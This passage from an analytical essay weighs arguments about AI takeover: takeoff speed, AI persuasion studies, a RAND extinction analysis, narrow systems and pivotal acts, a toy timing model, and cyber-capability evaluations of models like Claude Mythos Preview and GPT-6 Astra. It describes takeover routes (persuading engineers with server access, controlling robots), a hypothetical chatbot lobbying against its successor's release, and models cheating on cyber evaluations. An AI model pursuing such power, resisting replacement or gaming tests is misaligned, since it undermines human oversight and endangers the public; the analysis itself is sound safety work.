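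Kulveit and colleagues think resistance may fail because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. But Jedlička has a point about timing, because resistance would be easiest in the early stages, when people still have their votes and most of their economic weight. The comparison with oil states also allows for a better outcome. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it had strong institutions before it found the oil and continues to tax its workers. But conflict isn't necessarily safer than a quiet decline, since a conflict between states is one of the moments when Christiano expects automated systems to fail together.

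### Whether weaker AI transforms the economy first

Delegation and economic dependence both require AI to spread widely before any system is strong enough to take over by itself. Christiano has long argued that this will happen, and Yudkowsky that it probably won't.

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with about 3% normally. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because many people compete to build anything profitable, so a somewhat worse version of a valuable machine usually comes first. A slightly weaker AI that is already very useful should therefore arrive before one that could transform the world.

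Yudkowsky doubts that progress will be so smooth, and one of his main examples is human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in structure, yet only humans have built spacecraft. He also thinks that regulation and slow-moving institutions will keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so world output could look ordinary until an AI arrives that doesn't need anyone's permission. Christiano answers the evolution example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful.

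When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, they looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This modestly favours Yudkowsky, who had given it at least twice the probability, but an olympiad result is weak evidence about whether AI will spread through the economy before it becomes dangerous.

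The situation in late 2026 also fits parts of both views. As Christiano would expect, companies spend enormous sums on AI that most researchers would not call general. But world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years.

The dispute matters for the takeoff argument because it affects how many resources an AI would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overpowering the world's defences would take 10 million people a year. An escaped AI with the resources of 100 people would need a technology that multiplies its effort 100,000 times, and a self-replicating weapon is one of the few that might. AI systems that already did the work of 10 million people in companies and armies would need no multiplier, provided they acted together. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, that a powerful technology closes the gap, if the AI has escaped with few resources, but hardly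 at all if AI systems are already widely deployed.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about sudden jumps in ability, an AI could still start with substantial resources. The jump might happen inside a product that millions of people already use, or inside a company that can run hundreds of thousands of copies, as in *AI 2027*. Growth in world output is only a rough guide to the resources an AI could use for its own ends.

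### Persuasion

An AI with few resources of its own might persuade people to lend it theirs. This route to power is the closest to what language models already do, since it may need only text.

In *Persuasion Tools: AI Takeover Without AGI or Agency?* (2020), Kokotajlo imagined software that analyses audiences, chooses what people read, talks to them, and gets steadily better at changing their minds. The software would need neither general intelligence nor goals of its own. Political and ideological groups might use it on the public until people could no longer reason well together, and society might then lose its chance to deal with AI sensibly. He was speculating, but researchers have since measured how persuasive language models are.

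*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

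The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI side used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | Further change that AI achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
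| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the two studies that compared debaters before and after coaching, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

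The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. So far, these experiments show that the AI is a very fast and well-informed debater, but they give no sign that it has an uncanny power over people's minds.

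In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, they found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation study, they could no longer detect any effect.

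Winning these debates is far from gaining power, because someone who moves 13 points towards a policy hasn't handed over a password or command of anything. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI still has to reach its audience, and that few people outside a paid survey would give it 14 minutes of attention. The human persuaders in their study were strangers to the participants, so a trusted friend or colleague might do better. If rival campaigns all use AI, much of the effect may cancel out, and the companies that decide what their models will argue for could gain more influence than any campaign.

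An AI might only need to persuade one engineer with access to its servers, or a few officials, rather than the public, and it could talk to them every day for months. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* wins over the American government partly by giving it good advice for a long time. The experiments didn't test repeated conversations, or whether an AI could get somebody to break an important rule, so they provide little evidence either way about this kind of persuasion.

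### RAND's study of extinction

An AI might also use dangerous things that people already have. In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the exercise as a set of wargames, while Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* as an analysis of how an AI might exploit each threat.

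The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone and ignored whether it would want to.

They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and widely spread. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

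Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

The climate scenario is less familiar. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are much stronger than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not do this, because people could move towards the poles.

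Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it would not happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people after society began to collapse

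The greenhouse gases require no new invention, but someone would have to make them on an industrial scale without inspectors noticing. Like the atomic bomb, they take far too much labour and material to count as a powerful technology in this report's sense.

The study also set a much higher bar, extinction, than the takeoff argument does. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, far more than Sotala's catastrophe threshold of ten million deaths, and still leave billions alive. An AI trying to gain control may have no reason to kill everyone, so evidence that extinction is difficult is only weak evidence that a takeover is difficult.

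### Whether AI can do without human industry

Vermeer's last requirement is also the basis of a general objection to AI takeover scenarios, which is that AI depends on human industry for much more than electricity. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. Workers who discovered an AI's plans could also cut its power.

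The objection is strong against an AI that kills everyone early on but much weaker against one that leaves people at their jobs, because rulers can need people without obeying them. In the early twentieth century, Britain governed about 300 million people in India with about a thousand senior civil servants. Indian workers ran the railways, and most of the army's soldiers were Indian. In the accounts based on delegation and economic dependence, power-station crews likewise keep working because they are still paid, and they may never learn that anything has changed.

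Workers have some leverage over an AI as long as it needs them. Strikes and mass refusal to cooperate helped end British rule in India, but they took decades and required people who knew whom they were resisting. Kulveit and colleagues expect this leverage to shrink as machines take over more of the work, including the work of the police and the army. Karnofsky suggests that people might build their own replacements, by manufacturing large numbers of robots without knowing that an AI had left itself a way to control them.

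People would keep their leverage only as long as machines need them to mine, make chips and repair power lines. During that time, an AI would have good reason to keep its workers alive, but it could still control the institutions that employ them.

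## Whether a system short of AGI could get there

People would give an AI control of an army or an economy only if it could run one. A system well short of AGI couldn't, so the main way it could threaten the world is by producing a powerful technology, either for itself or for the people who use it. Whether this could happen before AGI depends on premises 5 to 7: the technology requires competence in fewer fields than AGI does, AI gains competence unevenly, and physical work adds no long delay.

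### Narrow abilities and specialised services

Writers on superintelligence worry about it because they assume it would have every ability a takeover requires. Sotala considers an AI that has only those abilities. He calls it a "dumb" AGI, although a system that is weak in most subjects isn't an AGI if the term means matching people at nearly all cognitive work.

Sceptics sometimes object that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to fear a machine that is "more intelligent" than people. Sotala replies that an AI needs to beat people only on the dimensions that matter for doing harm. The objection may even support the ordering argument, because premise 6 requires that abilities can vary separately.

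Sotala describes fear of a rival as a motive for striking early, and even a weak system may have that motive. In one of his scenarios, many such systems attack despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First aka. Deadly pre-Superintelligence*, an essay by LessWrong user yrimon, adds that an AI has reason to fear its successor if it can't ensure that the successor will share its goals. The essay suggests that a chatbot urging its users to lobby politicians against the release of the next version would be a warning sign.

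A weak system may also do harm if a person directs it to. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose books made molecular nanotechnology widely known, explains in detail how AI could reach superhuman engineering without any general agent. He treats AI as a growing set of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Developers combine these services to do larger jobs. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, has separate parts for vision, planning, speech recognition and language. Drexler thinks the same method could extend to designing and managing a space transport system under human direction.

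AI research is itself a set of tasks, so AI services can help develop more services. Progress could therefore speed up a great deal without any single AI that rewrites itself. Eventually, the services would perform nearly every task at a superhuman level. Drexler expects AGI agents to "follow rather than lead" because the services would already do whatever people might have wanted an AGI agent to do.

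He uses "AGI agent" to mean one system that pursues goals and can do almost anything. His complete set of services would also do nearly all cognitive work, so it would count as AGI if we judge by ability alone. The ordering argument concerns the period before the set is complete, when some services are superhuman and others are poor or missing. A service that designs molecules might arrive years before one that can manage a company.

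Drexler warns that these AI services could give bad actors more power, in ways nobody has yet imagined. He adds that other services could help detect and defend against them.

Since 2019, AI development has only partly followed this picture. Drexler expected broad systems to consist of many components trained for separate tasks. Companies have instead trained very large models on all kinds of text and then adapted them, so that one model can write software, discuss medicine and help prove theorems. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his follow-up, restates the framework with language models in mind and still holds that a flexible system of services can have general intelligence. But if one model underlies most of the services, improving it may improve many of them at once. This would shorten the time between the arrival of the first dangerous service and that of the last ordinary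 one.

### Whether invention takes general ability

In two long text conversations in September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about how separable such abilities are. Ngo thought that an AI could come to understand the world much better than people do while remaining poor at pursuing goals in it. Evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science, so he inferred that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be easier to build than one as good as Einstein at taking over the world. He imagined a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the results, but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month.

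Yudkowsky replied that a machine trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue cars, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thought that difficult intellectual tasks share far more than most people realise. The abilities that helped our ancestors make stone handaxes and outwit each other were also enough to design cars and nuclear power stations, though no part of the brain evolved for that purpose. He expected an AI trained hard enough on a sufficiently difficult problem to learn, by default, general methods that would also work on other problems, including how to manipulate people.

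Yudkowsky didn't claim that this applies to every task. He agreed with Ngo that machines already beat people at quite a few things without being able to take over the world. He also thought it plausible that somebody could build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not general. It would memorise a huge number of fairly shallow patterns from proofs and search through combinations of them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

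Science seemed much harder to separate, for three reasons:

- A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result.
- A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, so the AI must model that world.
- A scientist usually has to think up experiments, which means planning actions whose results will show which hypothesis is right.

Yudkowsky accepted that there are cases in between. For example, an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be more dangerous than a theorem-prover, but perhaps less dangerous than one that worked as an active scientist.

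Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system without general intelligence, had recently become very good at predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't have predicted this would happen so early. But he thought designing molecular machines must involve more than the same kind of thinking, because otherwise people could safely do it with the next version of AlphaFold, and he didn't believe they could. When asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without also being superhuman at manipulating people, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default".

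Both men thought ignorance could distort these judgements. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two skills have in common will think the skills are more separate than they are. Ngo said that people who don't know how skills work will also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and so assumed that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

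The evidence since 2021 doesn't clearly favour either of them. AI has progressed quickly in mathematics, as both would have expected, but the model that helped with the Riemann hypothesis was a general language model, not a specialised theorem-prover. GPT-6 Astra's high scores in both mathematics and hacking look like the result of skill in one field carrying over to the other, though developers can also train models intensively on each because computers can check the answers in both. Its weakness at business tasks is evidence against such broad transfer. Abilities seem to arrive in clusters of related fields, rather than separately or all at once.

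Ngo also gave a reason to think that people could fill the gaps in a less general AI. Yudkowsky had noted that no animal evolved to make itself iron claws, although they would be useful, because smelting iron takes general intelligence. Ngo answered that animals with a little human help might have turned out quite differently. Similarly, if an AI is good at designing experiments but can't keep a six-month project on course, a competent manager can do that for it.

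### Weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky also argued from the fact that nobody has found a weak pivotal act. Such an act would stop anyone else from building a world-destroying AI, and an AI could carry it out while still too weak to be dangerous itself. In the 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for one but couldn't agree on any.

Yudkowsky reasoned that if an AI barely smarter than a person could develop such a technology, the smartest people alive probably could too, and he would be gathering them instead of worrying about AI. He joked that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock were enough to save the world, but he thought an AI would have to be noticeably better than people at something like nanoengineering.

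Ngo suggested that an AI might help countries monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work together without fearing a secret race. Or it might produce evidence of danger compelling enough for leaders to agree to slow down. Yudkowsky thought that countries would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI would contribute little to it anyway. He thought persuading the leaders would take superhuman manipulation, which is one of the most dangerous abilities an AI could have.

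If Yudkowsky is right, premise 5 looks doubtful, because a technology that changes who controls the world would come only with systems well beyond human ability. He expected such systems soon after AGI, and thought that probably less than five years would separate roughly human-level AI from AI that could destroy the world if its makers scaled it up.

But stopping every AI project on Earth is much harder than causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is releasing self-replicating machines that melt all the advanced chips used for AI. He says he doesn't plan to do this and uses the example only to show how much power a pivotal act would need. The machines would have to find the chips, leave everything else alone and avoid killing anyone, while somebody who only wanted to kill ten million people would have none of these problems.

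His argument from human failure is also weaker for weapons. Many talented people would like to save the world, so their failure to find an easy way is decent evidence that there isn't one. But very few talented people want to kill millions of strangers, so it's possible that a skilled team could already build a terrible weapon but none has tried. In that case, an AI wouldn't need to be better than the best human experts, because it would only have to give their skills to somebody with worse intentions.

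Even if Yudkowsky is right that there are no weak pivotal acts, this mostly counts against an early decisive strategic advantage, and much less against Sotala's lower threshold, a major strategic advantage. Yrimon similarly objects to Yudkowsky's definition of a "powerful" AGI as one that can invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of the human state of the art. A much weaker AI might do enormous harm by bribing people to start a nuclear war. That would be a misuse of existing weapons, not a new technology, but it shows that the danger could begin far below Yudkowsky's definition.

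### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky described the kind of system he would try to build if he had to attempt a pivotal act. It would be a single AGI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one use for it. It would start with no knowledge of AI design, its programmers or any other minds. Its makers would attach an alarm to detect whether it had begun to reason about minds, and would abandon the line of research if the alarm went off. He thought this would probably still fail, but would be safer than a group of AI systems that watch each other for signs of deception.

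This concedes that the knowledge needed to invent a powerful technology could be narrow, but not necessarily that a narrow system could invent one. If an AI can design molecular machines without knowing anything about people, the work draws on far fewer fields than AGI covers, as premise 5 says. One reader questioned this, asking how Yudkowsky could know that the technology he had in mind could be designed without thinking about minds.

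He concedes much less about the ability to learn. The system he describes would be able to reason generally, though its makers would try to keep it away from certain subjects. They would need the alarm because the AI might work out those subjects for itself. In 2021 he told Ngo that an AI that designed nanosystems would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

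Drexler distinguishes between competence, which is what a system can already do, and learning, which is its capacity to become able to do more. The nanotechnology system isn't competent enough to be an AGI because it can't do most cognitive work, but if judged by its capacity to learn, it may be an AGI that has been trained in very few fields. Somebody could therefore develop the technology before any AI matched people in nearly all fields, but the gap might be short, since the same system could perhaps learn the other fields soon afterwards.

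A system that knows nothing about people would also take deliberate effort to build, since AI companies sell models that talk to customers and have little reason to make one. Yudkowsky was describing what careful builders should attempt, and he has never said it will happen first.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, has a different doubt. He questions whether making current AI models larger would be enough to produce nanotechnology. Many people expect transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to keep becoming more capable as they grow. He says that when he presses such people, they don't defend the claim that a large enough transformer would create nanotechnology. He thinks a true superintelligence might plausibly make rapid progress on it, perhaps in a few years or a decade.

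One person who replied to him agreed about nanofactories but expected language models with the right tools to help with smaller steps, such as better chip-making or getting bacteria to produce useful catalysts. Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that such steady improvements matter.

His observation is about how people argue, so it isn't strong evidence about what transformers can do. But Yudkowsky voiced a similar suspicion in 2021, that adding layers to a network like GPT-3 would probably not be enough to produce a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. A GPT-6 now exists, and people disagree about whether it is a true AGI. Its existence doesn't settle the matter, because developers have also added a lot of training by trial and error, along with software tools. The ordering argument depends on whether this whole combination can invent things, and a bare transformer is no longer a good guide to that.

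### An illustrative model of the order of events

A simple model can show how much these disagreements matter. Its numbers are invented, so its results are illustrations and not forecasts.

Suppose that AGI requires mastery of 20 fields. AI masters each field at a random time over the next ten years, with every moment equally likely and no connection between the fields. AGI arrives when AI masters the last of the 20. For any group of n fields, the average date of the last one is:

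10 × n / (n + 1) years

This gives:

- AGI, which needs all 20 fields: 10 × 20/21 ≈ 9.5 years
- a technology that needs three particular fields: 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 years

Now suppose that there are four such technologies, each needing three fields, and that no two of them share a field. Let u be the fraction of the ten years that has passed. The chance that AI has mastered all three fields for a given technology is u³, so the chance that none of the four is ready is (1 − u³)⁴. The average wait for the first one is the area under that curve:

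10 × ∫₀¹ (1 − u³)⁴ du = 10 × (1 − 1 + 6/7 − 2/5 + 1/13) ≈ 5.3 years

The first technology therefore comes about 4.2 years before AGI on average, even without assuming that dangerous fields are easier than others. It comes earlier only because each technology requires fewer fields than AGI does and any of several technologies could come first.

Changing the assumptions changes the lead a great deal:

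| Assumption | Average date of technology | Average date of AGI | Lead of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technology, three fields | 7.5 years | 9.5 years | 2.0 years |
| One technology, ten fields | 9.1 years | 9.5 years | 0.4 years |
| First of four, no shared fields | 5.3 years | 9.5 years | 4.2 years |
| First of four, with one field that all four need | 6.0 years | 9.5 years | 3.5 years |
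| First of four, but all 20 fields arrive together | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | None |
| First of four, plus five years to build it | 10.3 years | 9.5 years | None; AGI is 0.8 years earlier |

Yudkowsky would dispute both that the fields are independent and that the technology needs only three of them. If every hard invention draws on the same general methods, the fields arrive close together, and a technology that seems to need three of them needs the ability behind all 20. Ngo, Drexler and Sotala would defend a view closer to independence. In an intermediate case, where half of each field's date comes from a cause that all fields share, such as the size of the largest models, and half is independent, the average lead halves to 2.1 years.

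The model also omits the possibility that a weapon requires more than human skill. If AI needs two more years to get from human level to the level the weapon requires, the technology arrives two years later, and only about 2.2 years of the average lead remain for experiments and production. Gietelink Oldenziel's doubt applies to a more basic assumption, that AI masters every field within ten years.

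A delay of more than about 4.2 years removes the first technology's average lead over AGI, but a technology with little or no average lead can still arrive first. With a single three-field technology and a two-year delay, the average lead is almost zero, yet the technology comes before AGI in about 42% of cases.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that AI is equally likely to master any given field early or late, since it seems to master fields where a computer can check the answers first. A technology that needs only those fields could arrive further ahead of AGI than the model suggests. But if it also needs the last field AI masters, it would have no lead over AGI, however early AI mastered the others.

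### Experiments, practice and manufacturing

Suppose a project would take people ten years, three of thinking and seven of experiments and construction. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need seven years, unless it also reduced the physical work. Seven years is longer than the 4.2-year lead in the model. Three kinds of work could delay an AI that thinks very well.

If two theories fit all the available data, more thought can't show which is true, and someone has to do a new experiment. A reader who disagreed with Yudkowsky about nanotechnology argued similarly that even a superintelligence couldn't skip the research by simulating matter at the nanoscale from published results, which come from many laboratories with different equipment and technicians.

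AlphaFold 2, sometimes cited as an example of thought replacing experiment, relies on many past experiments. It can predict in minutes a protein structure that might take a laboratory months to measure, but DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about five decades. In a field without such a collection, an AI would have to start by building one. It might still need fewer experiments than people do, since choosing informative experiments depends partly on reasoning. How many fewer is unknown, and probably differs a lot between fields.

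Some skills also come only with practice. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that nobody had built one from written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had spent time with people from a laboratory that already had a working laser, and even they often struggled. The instructions left out necessary details because the experts didn't always know which ones mattered, not because the details were secret.

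An AI that learned only from text would have the same gaps as those instructions. It could do better if it watched experts at work or coached a beginner through each mistake. Drexler also points out that machines can pool their experience and copy a skill by downloading software, whereas every human beginner has to start again. A thousand laboratory robots could gather a year's worth of practice in about nine hours. This works only if the practice can happen in parallel, though. If each attempt takes a month and depends on the result of the previous one, a thousand robots will not finish 12 attempts any sooner than one.

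Manufacturing can take much longer than design. In January 2020 the American company Moderna and government scientists settled on the sequence for a Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, after a period spent mostly on trials and preparing for large-scale production. A person who wanted to do harm would skip the safety trials, so the delay for a weapon might be much shorter. But Moderna could move so fast only because it had spent about a decade on the underlying methods and already owned a factory.

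Yudkowsky remarked to Ngo that asking someone in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine like Moderna's isn't very different from asking for a hundred million. He was talking about thinking abilities, but the remark is also true of physical equipment, because most of the difficulty is in making the first dose. The delay could be weeks if suitable equipment already exists and its owners sell their services to strangers, but it could be many years if someone has to invent the equipment.

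Much of the delay could also pass before AI masters the last field, if a government or company built laboratories and factories in advance, expecting better designs to come. A small group would find this harder, because it has less money and more reason to avoid attention.

If a weapon takes five years of experiments and construction, that delay makes it unlikely to arrive before AGI. But a long delay would hold up an AGI too, and if the AGI needed the same five years, it couldn't use the weapon for a fast takeoff.

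## Breaking into software on a large scale

An attack on software avoids most of the delays of experiments and manufacturing, because an AI can do nearly all the work on a computer. Language models have come closer to this technology than to any other candidate. By late 2026 they could find previously unknown flaws in widely used programs and turn them into working attacks, and criminals had begun to use AI agents for parts of real break-ins. It is much less clear whether anyone could use this ability to kill millions of people or dominate a state.

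### Why hacking suits language models

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over private data. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. A hardened system has several layers of defence, so one exploit may not be enough. Inside a company's network, the attacker also has to work out which machines matter and reach them without anyone noticing.

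A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's makers don't know about, so they have had no time to fix it. When they find out, they publish a patch, but it protects only the users who install it.

Programs are text, and models have learned from an enormous amount of published code. Testing an exploit is quick and usually has a clear result, because the exploit either runs the forbidden command or doesn't. A model can practise on a private copy of a program, where a failed attempt uses few resources and alerts nobody, and developers can use the results to train the next model. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread dangerous weapons, describes cyberattacks as limited almost entirely by expertise, unlike nuclear weapons.

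Hiding is harder to practise than breaking in. An attacker who sets off an alarm may never learn which action caused it, and a private copy of a program doesn't include the people who monitor a real network. This is a reason to expect models to become good at breaking in before they become good at staying hidden.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must exploit a weakness in a target and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

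A real attack joins many such tasks together. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives newer results:

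| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's result as a sign that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

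The two versions of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts each at The Last Ones and finished it nine times in total. If they were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Small gains in reliability can have a large effect on a long attack. Suppose that a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps with the same probability, and that one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then:

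- 0.90³² ≈ 3%
- 0.963³² ≈ 30%
- 0.984³² ≈ 60%

Raising a model's success rate on each step from about 96% to about 98% doubles its success rate on the complete attack, so a model may seem unable to carry out complete attacks until shortly before it can.

These simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. The model starts with access to a small network that has weaknesses, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill.

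AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth each year.

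Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded this trend. A time horizon of 16 minutes that doubles every 4.7 months would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months after it released Sonnet 4.5, and by May the model was completing all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

Six tasks are weak evidence of a trend, and AISI has few human completion times for comparison. It doesn't know whether the two models are exceptions or the start of faster progress. But its method understates what models can do, because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

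### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI has its own rules for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework. Under these rules, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems from a distance. It also qualifies if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*. The level above is Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

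- The model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and two days later it began the release.

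Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days.

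The tests that experts supervised are more informative. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of two hardened and widely used programs, a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to break into them. The experts could watch for safety and check the results but couldn't offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to gain full control within 12 hours of starting.

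OpenAI also worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, and the results were more mixed. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
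| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on challenges labelled hard than on those labelled easy, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Astra's attacks was on a browser whose sandbox, an important protective layer, had been switched off.

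The first condition for Critical refers to many hardened systems, but the public evidence comes mainly from one browser and one operating system. Astra seems able to break into hardened software without help sometimes, but nobody has shown publicly that it can do so across many systems. OpenAI still had good reason to apply its strictest safeguards, because rating such a model too low could do much more harm than rating it too high.

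OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs monitor conversations and can block an answer. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also mistakenly block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

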